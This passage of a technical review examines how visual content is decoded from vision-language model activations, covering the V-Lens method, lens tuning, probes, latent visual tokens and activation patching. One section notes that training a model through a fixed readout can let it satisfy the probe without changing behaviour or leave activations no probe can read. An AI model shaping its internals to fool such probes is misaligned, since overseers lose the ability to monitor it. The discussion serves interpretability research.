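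They generated four images from every fourth layer of two encoders, and collected answers from people and GPT-4V to about 66,000 questions, such as whether an image contained a dog. A cow appeared by layer 8 of 24, but the image for "a pink snail and an orange donut" was correct only at the last layer. Common animals such as kangaroos appeared early, and rare ones such as the dik-dik appeared mostly in the top layers.

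Toker and colleagues conclude that the encoder builds complex scenes and rare concepts gradually. However, the diffusion model learned to draw using only the last layer's output. An earlier activation may already specify a dik-dik in a format the diffusion model can't use, and the diffusion model may need a closer match to the last layer's format for an animal it has rarely drawn. The main results also cover only prompts whose last-layer pictures were all correct, so the last layer was bound to score best.

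### How the V-Lens works

Braun and colleagues extended the idea to unified models, which generate both text and images. The activation can then come from any word in a question, a story or the model's own reply. Their method, the V-Lens, inserts this activation into a short drawing request, "a photo of a thing", in place of the activation at "thing". The model's own image generator then draws the request. (*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) uses the name V-Lens for a different method, which ranks words and draws nothing.)

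Activations have different averages and spreads at different layers, so the V-Lens first adjusts them. Suppose h comes from layer ℓ and goes into layer R. For each layer, μ is the average activation and σ lists the spread of each coordinate. The typical distance from the average at layer R is s_R. The inserted activation v is

x = h − μ_ℓ

v = μ_R + s_R · Dx / ‖Dx‖

where D multiplies each coordinate by its spread at layer R divided by its spread at layer ℓ.

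For example, if h = (12, 3) and μ_ℓ = (10, 2), then x = (2, 1). With spreads of (2, 0.5) at layer ℓ and (3, 2) at layer R, D multiplies the coordinates by 1.5 and 4, which gives (3, 4), a vector of length 5. If s_R = 10, this becomes (6, 8), and adding μ_R = (1, 0) gives v = (7, 8).

Subtracting the average removes what all activations at that layer have in common. Setting the length to s_R also removes the activation's distance from the average, so an activation twice as far away in the same direction gives the same v. The picture therefore can't show anything the model stores in that distance.

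Braun and colleagues estimated the averages and spreads from ordinary text and fitted nothing to pictures, so the V-Lens can't memorise pairs of activations and pictures. To choose R for each model, they took the activations of 12 nouns, such as "spider" and "piano", from a plain sentence that named the object. They set R to the latest layer at which CLIP recognised the most drawings, which was all 12 in every model. Like a recovery check, this shows that the generator can draw common objects from a single activation when the text names them.

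The generator still has a prior. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a prior in a similar method that answers in text. When they took the activation at "broccoli" from a sentence about purple broccoli and inserted it into a question about the object's colour, the model answered "green". Across four language models, faithful answers were 12 to 28 percent less common when the model strongly associated the object with another colour.

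The layers after R could also infer the object. If the activation contains only "biggest land animal", they might turn this into an elephant while processing the drawing request. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found a related problem with text descriptions of activations. On a set of factual questions, Llama 3 scored 64 percent from the original text alone, the same as the better of two methods that used its activations. In BAGEL, one of the unified models, R is layer 8, so 20 layers still process the inserted activation. In Show-o2, R is the last layer, which leaves much less room for further reasoning.

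### The same word in two contexts

When no true image exists, the main test is to keep the word and change the text around it. Braun and colleagues wrote 30 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair describe different objects, but both descriptions end with the same word. In one pair, the first question describes a huge land animal with a trunk and tusks, and the second describes a whiskered Arctic animal with flippers and long tusks. The picture decoded from the activation at "tusks" should show an elephant for the first question and a walrus for the second. A pair counts only if both pictures are right, so a generator that always produces an elephant for "tusks" gets no credit for this pair.

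The researchers also tested 20 words with two meanings, such as "bat" (the animal and the baseball bat). Each word appears twice in one sentence, once with each meaning, and both pictures must be right. They averaged the results over both orders of the meanings, so a word can score a half.

To estimate chance performance, they rescored the test 10,000 times, each time randomly swapping the two correct answers within pairs. The p-value is the share of these relabellings that scored at least as well as the true labels.

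| Model | Unnamed objects, pairs right | p-value | Two meanings, words right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 2 of 30 | 0.25 | 12.5 of 20 |
| Show-o2 | 8 of 30 | 0.004 | 15 of 20 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 4 of 30 | 0.064 | 15 of 20 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 6 of 30 | 0.016 | 15 of 20 |

The p-values for unnamed objects depend almost entirely on the number of correct pairs. Swapping the labels of a correct pair makes both its pictures wrong, and the published chance levels imply that no pair had its two objects reversed. A relabelling can therefore match the true score only if it leaves every correct pair unswapped. The probability of this is (1/2)² = 0.25 for BAGEL, which has two correct pairs, and (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.004 for Show-o2, which has eight. A model needs at least five correct pairs for a p-value below 0.05, so the results for BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 are not significantly above chance.

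The results for words with two meanings are much stronger, with a p-value of 0.0001 for all four models. Liquid and Janus-Pro, which generate images piece by piece instead of by diffusion, also got 12 and 11.5 words right. The task is easier because the text names the object and gives clues such as "furry" just before it. The results show that context affects the activation, but not that the models can infer an object the text leaves out.

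### The word without its activation

Another control is to put the word itself in the drawing request, instead of its activation from the question. If "a photo of an animal" already produces an elephant, then an elephant produced from the activation at "animal" is weak evidence that the activation encoded one.

Braun and colleagues used this control when comparing versions of their method on three of the models. They used one set of questions to choose a version and tested it on new ones. The scores are the average share of correctly answered questions for which the pictures showed the unnamed object.

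| What goes into the drawing request | Validation questions | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| The activation after final normalisation, as in Diffusion Lens | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| The activation, unchanged | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| The activation, adjusted by the V-Lens | 0.54 | 0.33 |

The fresh questions were probably harder than the validation questions, because the unchanged activation lost about as much on them as the chosen version did. Choosing that version for its validation score could have inflated that score, but not the unchanged activation's. When the comparison also included words with two meanings, the V-Lens scored 0.47 on fresh items and the unchanged activation scored 0.45, so the adjustment helps mainly with unnamed objects.

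The word alone also had fewer chances to succeed, because it is the same at every layer. For each question, the researchers read the activations of two words at six or seven layers and counted a success if any activation gave the right picture. A null-signal control, using activations from unrelated questions at the same layers, would have had as many attempts.

### Repeated drawings and judges

A generator starts from random noise, so one picture may show the right object by luck. Braun and colleagues drew three pictures from each activation and required at least two to be right. If a single picture is right by luck 10 percent of the time, the activation passes only 2.8 percent of the time. But if the prior produces the object in 90 percent of pictures, the activation passes 97 percent of the time.

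Three vision-language models judged what each picture showed without seeing the text. They chose from four options: the intended object, an alternative, both or neither. A picture counted as showing the intended object only if at least two judges chose that object alone. Together, the judges were right on 146 of 156 calibration pictures whose contents the researchers knew. They were right on all 24 that showed neither object, but with so few examples, the true error rate on such pictures could still be as high as about 12 percent.

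Three people also rated 600 pictures each and agreed with the judges on 95, 93 and 88 percent of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.76 and 0.84. Kappa between Toker and colleagues' human annotators ranged from 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the question.

Agreement between judges and people is evidence that the description of the picture is correct, but not that the picture's content came from the activation. The short list of options also makes some mistakes hard to detect, because a judge might choose the intended animal when the picture shows a similar one.

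### Readings from words with little meaning

Braun and colleagues also wrote 16 questions that a model can answer only by identifying an unnamed object, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly without naming the object. For all four diffusion-based models and Liquid, the pictures at the last word of the description, here "webs", showed the object in at least two-thirds of these questions. That rate is far higher than in the paired test, but "webs" suggests a spider in almost any context, and these questions are not paired with ones that have a different answer.

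In Show-o2, the token just before the answer is the same line break in every question, and it has no meaning of its own. At layer 24, pictures decoded from its activation showed the right object in 11 of 15 questions. The usual associations of a line break can't explain 11 correct pictures of different objects. At layer 27 the count fell to zero, although the generator could still draw all 15 objects at that layer when a plain sentence named them.

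In another test, the researchers asked Show-o2 to think about a bicycle while copying an unrelated sentence. All three pictures decoded from the activation at "the" in the copy showed a bicycle, and none did when they asked it to think about a rose instead. The instruction named the object, so the model didn't have to infer it. But the copied sentence was the same in both cases, so the bicycle must have come from the instruction.

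Methods that read activations as words provide a further check. At layer R, these methods rarely ranked the object's name among the ten most likely words, even where the V-Lens drew the object. At later tokens in HunyuanImage-3.0, the simplest of them found the name for 8 of 12 questions, while the V-Lens drew the object for only one.

### Training an activation to produce the right picture

The V-Lens did badly on pronouns. In "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it.", the activation at "it" should decode to a picture of a sandwich. If the last sentence is "He lit it." instead, the picture should show a candle. Show-o2 got both pictures right in 16 of 20 such pairs, SenseNova-U1 in 4, and BAGEL and HunyuanImage-3.0 in none, although these models often answered questions about the pronoun correctly.

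Braun and colleagues then trained those three models to produce activations that give the right picture, which they call lens tuning. They add random noise ε to a target picture z, so that zₜ = (1 − t)z + tε, and minimise

E‖f(zₜ, t, c(h)) − (ε − z)‖²

Here f is the model's image generator and c(h) is the drawing request containing the activation at "it". The loss is low when the request helps the generator recover the target picture from the noise. The generator's weights stay fixed, and training changes only small sets of weights added to the text layers before R. The target pictures are the model's own drawings of the object "it" refers to.

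The table shows the share of pairs with both pictures right. None of the test texts appeared in training.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | Unseen verbs | Unseen nouns | Unseen sentence forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 2% | 86% | 70% | 93% | 96% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 11% | 94% | 84% | 99% | 99% |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 6% | 86% | 71% | 94% | 92% |

Unseen verbs were the hardest, probably because the verb determines which object the pronoun refers to. With an unseen noun, the familiar verb still shows what kind of object to choose.

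Training BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 to name the object in words hardly improved their pictures. Training the activation at "it" to resemble the activation at the object's name worked better, reaching 68 percent in BAGEL and 85 percent in SenseNova-U1 without using any pictures. After the researchers tuned both models on pictures of the wrong object, no pair showed the right objects.

### Effects on the model's answers

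In a separate experiment, Braun and colleagues wrote 80 short stories about objects that may or may not change. A slice of white bread spends three minutes in a toaster in one story and stays in its bag in another. The model is then asked whether the bread is now white or brown. Because the models tend to pick the option in one position, an answer counts only if it is right with the options in both orders. The researchers tuned two models on pictures of the right outcome or the wrong one, with three training runs each.

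| Model | Pictures used in training | Correct answers | Correct pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o2 | None | 36.3% | 52.5% |
| Show-o2 | Wrong outcome | 34.6% | 27.1% |
| Show-o2 | Right outcome | 49.6% | 73.3% |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | None | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | Wrong outcome | 47.5% | 45.8% |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | Right outcome | 50.8% | 64.6% |

In Show-o2, only pictures of the right outcome improved the answers, and the gain ranged from 4 to 19 extra stories across runs. In HunyuanImage-3.0, training on pictures of the wrong outcome produced a gain of 7.5 points, compared with 10.8 for the right outcome, so most of the improvement doesn't seem to depend on the pictures being correct. These results all come from stories used in training, so they don't show whether the improvement carries over to new ones.

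The researchers had also tuned three copies of Show-o2 on another 56 stories. While the original model answered each question about these stories, they replaced its activation at the object's word, at every layer, with a tuned copy's. The number of correct answers rose from 41 to 47, 47 and 49 for the three copies. The replacement reproduced between 21 and 39 percent of the tuned copies' gain in preference for the right answer.

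This connects the tuned activations to the answers, but not specifically to what the pictures show. When the researchers replaced only the activation at layer 27, which the V-Lens uses in Show-o2, the preference hardly changed and 40 answers were correct, so the effect must come mainly from earlier layers. They didn't transfer activations from a copy tuned on wrong pictures, which could have shown whether the pictures' content mattered.

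### When the decoder is also the training target

Before lens tuning, the activation at "it" had not been trained to produce a particular picture through the V-Lens, so a correct picture was some evidence of how the model represented the pronoun. After tuning, the picture also reflects what the activation was trained to produce. In Show-o2, tuning on wrong outcomes halved the share of correct pictures, while the answers stayed about the same. Someone who judged the model by its pictures would wrongly conclude that it understood the stories much less well than before.

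A correct picture can also be misleading. After SenseNova-U1 was trained to make the activation at "it" resemble the one at the object's name, 85 percent of pairs gave the right pictures. But the model could name the object in only 5 percent of texts, down from 83 percent before training.

Researchers face the same problem when they train a model against a probe, since the model may learn to satisfy the probe without changing its behaviour. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested for this with probes that the training hadn't used and with new ones fitted afterwards. In their main experiment, a small language model learned to prefer replies that one probe rated as less toxic. Toxic replies fell from 23 to 14 percent, and new probes still detected toxicity with an area under the curve of 0.926, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. This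 is one noisy run, but it suggests that training through a readout doesn't always destroy the information that the readout relies on.

A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* worries more about methods that keep refitting the probe during training than about those that use a fixed probe, because refitting may leave the model with activations that no probe can easily read. With a fixed probe, researchers can probably fit another one afterwards. Lens tuning uses a fixed lens, so researchers could train a separate visual decoder on the tuned model's activations and check whether it also draws the sandwich.

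Braun and colleagues didn't do this, but two of their other measurements don't use the V-Lens. In the first, they added "A photo of it." to the full text and let the model draw normally. The share of pairs with both pictures right rose only from 1 to 9 percent in BAGEL and from 8 to 15 percent in SenseNova-U1. In the second, they tested the models on types of pronoun questions that no training method had used. Accuracy stayed at 76 percent in BAGEL, fell from 82 to 78 percent in SenseNova-U1, and rose from 71 to 75 percent in HunyuanImage-3.0. Most of the improvement therefore appears only when measured with the lens used in training.

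The results on unseen texts are still evidence about the tuned models. The image generator didn't change, so it can consistently draw the right object for a new sentence only if the activation encodes which object that is. But tuning changed the text layers that produce this activation, so the picture doesn't show how the original model represented the pronoun. To study that, researchers have to use the original model's pictures, even though the V-Lens got both pictures right in only 2 to 11 percent of pairs.

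## What a successful or failed reading says about the network

Before tuning, the V-Lens rarely drew the right object for a pronoun, even though the models often answered questions about the pronoun correctly. A failed reading is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information. A successful reading shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, and a decoder might have extracted it just as well from the untrained network.

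### Three ways to find nothing

Even with a two-pixel image, a decoder can fail because the activation lacks the content, because the network stores the content in a form this decoder can't read, or because the decoder was trained on different activations.

| Why the decoder fails | Two-pixel example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The content is absent | The network outputs x₁ + x₂, and the decoder has to tell (1,0) from (0,1) | Two inputs with different content give the same activation |
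| This decoder can't read the format | The network outputs both pixels, and a linear probe has to tell whether they match | A more flexible decoder succeeds |
| The decoder learned from other activations | The decoder learned from x₁ + x₂ but receives 2 − x₁ − x₂ | The same decoder succeeds after retraining |

The linear probe can get at most three of the four images right, although it has both pixels. A probe with one extra layer can get all four. The decoder that learned from the sum returns (1,1) for the image (0,0) when it is given 2 − x₁ − x₂ instead, although this value contains the same information as the sum.

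Since large networks rarely give two inputs exactly the same activation, claims that something is absent usually rest on decoders that failed.

### Images in a language model's activations

Yu and colleagues made such a claim when their decoder produced only noise from a language model's activations. Jin and colleagues, who studied how photographs leak from split vision-language models, got much better images from activations about two-thirds of the way through the language models in Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The peak signal-to-noise ratio was 19.2 dB for faces with both models, and 17.4 and 16.6 dB for everyday scenes. A typical pixel was therefore off by 0.11 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes an image blurry but far from noise.

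The result depended heavily on the decoder. On the same Qwen3-VL activations for faces, three earlier methods scored 6.3, 7.6 and 15.6 dB. A plain mid-grey picture always scores at least 6 dB, so someone who had tried only the weakest method might have concluded that the activations no longer contained the image.

Some of the 19.2 dB may come from the decoder's prior, since faces look alike. Jin and colleagues also ran a classifier on the decoded faces to check ten attributes, such as glasses and hair colour. The classifier was right 84 percent of the time on faces decoded from Qwen3-VL's last layer and 94 percent of the time on the original photographs. But some of the attributes are rare (only one face in a subset of 192 had a moustache), so a decoder that always produced a typical face could also score well.

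Linear probes give better evidence because the researchers scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faces with the attribute and the accuracy on faces without it. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the probes averaged 77 percent at Qwen3-VL's last layer and 79 percent at LLaVA's.

Depth in the network doesn't seem to explain the conflict with Yu and colleagues' results. In Qwen3-VL, the quality of face reconstructions fell only from 21.7 dB at the first layer to 17.7 dB at the last. Differences in training may matter more. Qwen3-VL and LLaVA learned from images and text together, whereas Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a text model to write skin analyses from coded faces, and that model may have discarded more of the picture. Yu and colleagues also used a different decoder, which may not have trained properly. Using the same decoder on both kinds of model would help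 separate these explanations.

### Testing for presence without a decoder

Jin and colleagues also derived a condition under which some decoder must be able to recover a property, at least for images close to a given one. Let c be the content of interest and u everything else that can vary, such as brightness. J_c and J_u are matrices that give the change in h for a small change in c or u. Then compute

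S = (I − J_u J_u⁺) J_c

where J_u⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J_u. The matrix in brackets removes every change in h that a change in u could also have produced. If every possible small change in c still leaves some trace in S, then c is recoverable nearby, provided that h varies smoothly.

For example, suppose c is the first pixel and u is the second. If the network outputs only their sum, J_c and J_u are both 1, so S is 0 and the condition fails. If the network outputs both the sum and the first pixel, J_c = (1, 1) and J_u = (1, 0). Removing the component of J_c along J_u leaves S = (0, 1), so the first pixel is recoverable.

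The researchers computed S for 100 images at seven layers of each model, using two sets of content directions. The condition held in all 2,800 cases. On average, between 70 and 97 percent of the weakest response remained after they removed the effects of brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and sharpness.

This result makes it unlikely that these language models completely erase the tested properties, but it doesn't show how easily a decoder could learn to extract them. The test covered at most 16 directions of each kind, in activations with hundreds of thousands of numbers, and so few directions would rarely cancel even in a network with random weights. The test also started from the image tokens that enter the language model, so it can't detect what the vision encoder had already lost.

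### Depth that a model's own maps lose

A model can also fail to draw content that a probe finds in its activations. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and other simple shapes on a flat surface, then trained linear probes to predict each object's position from the activations of Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The probes predicted depth with an R² of 0.93 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

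He also asked the models to give the coordinates of every object as if viewed from above. The ratio of depth to width in these maps was only 0.25 and 0.31 of the true ratio, so the scenes looked flattened. Someone who saw only the maps would probably conclude that the models had lost most of the depth.

Dan points out that the comparison favours the probes. The probes were trained on the true positions, so they could learn to correct any consistent flattening, while the models had no training on the task. Dan also used the exact outline of each object to select which activations the probes received.

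The probes also don't show that the models computed depth, because in these scenes an object's position in the picture nearly determines how far away it is. A linear model given exact pixel measurements and no activations predicted depth with an R² of 0.87, and a more flexible model reached 0.95. So although the information in the picture reaches the language model, the probe may be calculating depth from it.

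### The typical colour of a grey banana

In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) asked whether vision encoders preserve an object's usual colour when the photograph contains no colour. They collected photographs of 708 kinds of object, such as bananas, and labelled each kind with one of ten colours. They converted the photographs to greyscale, evened out the brightness, and trained linear probes to predict the usual colour. They tested the probes only on kinds of object that weren't in the training data.

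Accuracy was 40 to 44 percent for five encoders, compared with 14 percent for always guessing the most common colour. As a check, Chen and colleagues also used greyscale versions of photographs with recoloured objects. The probes could still predict the usual colour, but not the altered one. The yellow of a banana decoded from such an activation may therefore come from the object's identity, like the yellow of the recoloured giraffe.

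The researchers then compared encoders before and after their integration into vision-language models. In Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, probes were less accurate on the integrated encoder than on the original CLIP encoder, especially at recognising objects. But probes on the language model's layers regained most of the lost accuracy. These layers receive the photograph only through the encoder, so by the data-processing inequality the encoder's activations must still have contained the information. Chen and colleagues describe this change as "reformatting rather than removal".

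Some of the apparent loss may also arise because the probe received an average over all image patches, while the rest of the model receives the patches separately.

When the researchers gave the models blank images, the probes did about as well as always guessing the most common colour, so the answers weren't coming from the prompt or the language model's general knowledge. The probes needed the photograph, but this control doesn't show whether they relied on the object's identity or on textures that often go with a colour.

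The models' answers were sometimes much less accurate than the probes' predictions. A probe on PaliGemma predicted the usual colour for 43 percent of the objects, but the model named it for only 4 percent. Always answering "white" would have scored 14 percent, so PaliGemma's low score may partly reflect a misunderstood question or the wrong format.

### Latent visual tokens

Before they answer, some vision-language models produce a few activations instead of words. Their developers intend these latent visual tokens to work like a mental picture. Training pushes the tokens to resemble an encoder's activations for a helpful image, often a close-up of the relevant part of the photograph.

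Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues tested four such models by replacing the latent tokens with zeros, random noise or tokens made from an unrelated image, or by leaving them out (*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, 2026). For every model on both main benchmarks, at least one of these changes kept accuracy within 2 percentage points of the original. One such result is enough to show that the model doesn't need the original tokens. A drop in accuracy is weaker evidence that it does need them, because the unfamiliar input may itself have disrupted the model.

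The researchers also inserted what they call oracle tokens, which are computed from the correct close-up. These contained relevant visual content but hardly improved accuracy. One version of the LanteRn model answered 79 percent of questions correctly with oracle tokens, 78 percent with its own tokens, and 78 to 80 percent with the replacements. Even a perfect picture decoded from these tokens would therefore not have shown what the model based its answers on.

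Viveiros and colleagues suspected that the model did not need the tokens because the photograph already contained the same close-up. After they retrained LanteRn on photographs with the relevant region hidden, accuracy was 75 percent with oracle tokens and about 60 percent with replacements. In another test, the model had to rotate Tetris-like shapes, and the oracle tokens came from an image that showed the rotation. Accuracy was 86 percent with these tokens and 25 to 30 percent with replacements, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

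The model can therefore learn to use latent tokens when they provide something it can't easily get elsewhere. But with its own tokens it solved only 33 percent of the rotation problems, about the same as a version trained with empty placeholders. Its own tokens were also nearly identical across problems, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. This similarity alone doesn't prove they were empty, because small differences can still carry information.

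In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on Monet, one of the same four models. Setting every latent token to the same list of numbers changed overall accuracy by at most 1 percentage point on three benchmarks. They also wrote 30 questions about the image regions that the tokens were supposed to represent. Monet answered 77 percent correctly when given the photograph, but when given only the latent tokens it did worse than models that guessed from the text of the question.

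This second result is a failed reading, with the same possible explanations as any other. Even if the tokens contained the answers, Monet may have been unable to use them without a photograph because it had never trained without one.

Li and colleagues contrast the latent tokens with written descriptions from a model trained to describe its intermediate images in words. When they rewrote the descriptions to lead to a wrong answer, the model's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 86 to 22 percent. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the replacement tokens in Monet didn't point to any answer.

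### When the gain comes from the markers

Latent tokens can improve accuracy even if their content doesn't matter. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, separated the latent tokens from the two learned markers that show where the tokens start and end. The researchers trained a model, MVH, whose latent tokens vary more with the image than those of earlier models, and compared it with Monet and another model, ILVR.

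Changing the content of the latent tokens moved average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. In most versions of MVH and ILVR, keeping only the markers preserved 78 to 100 percent of the correct answers that the model gave with latent tokens but not without them. The markers may help by changing the format of the response or which parts of the image the model attends to.

Guo and colleagues also replaced the tokens for one question with those for another. The model then gave the other question's answer 5 to 13 percent of the time. The researchers compare this with a chance rate of 25 percent, but that baseline is too high, because the model still had the original image. A model that ignored the replacement and answered 75 percent of four-option questions correctly would give any particular wrong answer about 8 percent of the time. The replacement therefore seems to have had little effect.

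### Activation patching

The swap is an example of activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, used it to find out which activations determine a model's answer. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on two images with the same question but different answers, then copied some activations from the second run into the first. If ỹ is the answer to the second image, the effect is

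(P_patched(ỹ) − P_first(ỹ)) / (P_second(ỹ) − P_first(ỹ))

Suppose the model gives "left" a probability of 0.1 for the first image and 0.9 for the second. If copying raises the first probability to 0.7, the score is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, so the copied activations account for three-quarters of the difference.

The researchers copied the activations at the question's words in every layer from one run to the other and left those at the image positions unchanged. The words were identical in both runs, so any difference between these activations had to come from the image. The table shows how often the model's answer followed the copied activations instead of the image.

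| Task | Simple shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Where one object is relative to another | 98% | 91% |
| Where an object is in the image | 0% | 90% |
| What an object is | 0% | 3% |

The visual information at the word positions was almost always enough to determine the answer about relations between objects, but it had almost no effect on naming an object. A visual decoder applied to the image positions could therefore draw the right scene in both tasks, although in later layers only the object's name would still depend on the activations at those positions. When the question listed the possible answers, activations at the word positions also affected object naming.

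Salazar and colleagues warn against drawing the same conclusions from removing information, because removal shows what a network can do without that information rather than what it normally does. When they blocked the direct route from the image to the answer, the model could often still answer using the words.

Similarly, a model that stays accurate without its latent tokens might normally use them and fall back on the photograph when they are missing. Swapping in tokens with different content is a better test, because a model that normally uses them should then sometimes give the wrong answer. Guo and colleagues' swaps had little effect, which makes such a fallback less likely.

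Patching shows that a set of activations affects the answer, but the two runs may differ in many ways, so to test whether a network uses the kettle in a decoded picture, the two photographs should differ only in the kettle. Even then, related properties can be hard to separate. When Dan exchanged the depths of two objects in the activations, using four times the normal change, 7 to 9 percent of answers flipped, compared with 2 to 3 percent for random changes of similar size. But distant objects were also higher in the picture, so the edit may have changed the model's estimate of height instead. Exchanging pixel-art symbols, as in *Pixel Auto-Encoder*, changes a chosen part of a reading more directly, but it works only in a model that takes the pictures as input.

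### The untrained-network control

Even a reading that matches the input perfectly may not show anything about what the network has learned. To check, researchers can run the same photographs through a network with the same architecture but random weights, and train a new decoder on its activations. If the new decoder's pictures are equally good, the original reading is not evidence of what the network learned in training.

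Random weights can preserve an image very well. In the two-pixel example, suppose the weights start at 0.3 and 0.8, so h = 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂. The four possible images give 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.1, and a decoder can recover every one. Training makes the decoded images worse because the two weights become equal, so h depends only on how many pixels are on, not on where they are. The best decoder then gets only three out of four images right on average. Larger layers with random weights can also preserve the image, since a square matrix of random numbers almost always has an inverse.

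For a fair comparison, researchers should rescale both sets of activations in the same way and give both decoders the same training.

The random-network control matters for probes too. Dan's pixel measurements play a similar role, since they show how much a probe can predict without the network. On a difficult set of statements, a probe at the 4B model's last position before the answer was 65.8 percent accurate, and a predictor that used only the measurements was 65.2 percent accurate. But the measurements were exact and already separated the objects, which a random network's activations would not do.

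When a probe predicts the typical colours of objects, an untrained network would be a stricter baseline than guessing, which is right 14 percent of the time. Random weights can preserve outlines and textures, some of which go with particular colours, so a probe might do better than guessing even on an untrained encoder. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 42 percent with the smallest version of the encoder DINOv2 to 48 percent with the largest. This fits the idea that larger encoders learn more about objects, but a larger random network would also give the probe more features to work with. Comparing the trained and untrained versions at each size would show how much training had added in a form that a linear probe can read.

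Researchers who study what a network has learned need this control, but for privacy it makes no difference whether the weights are random.
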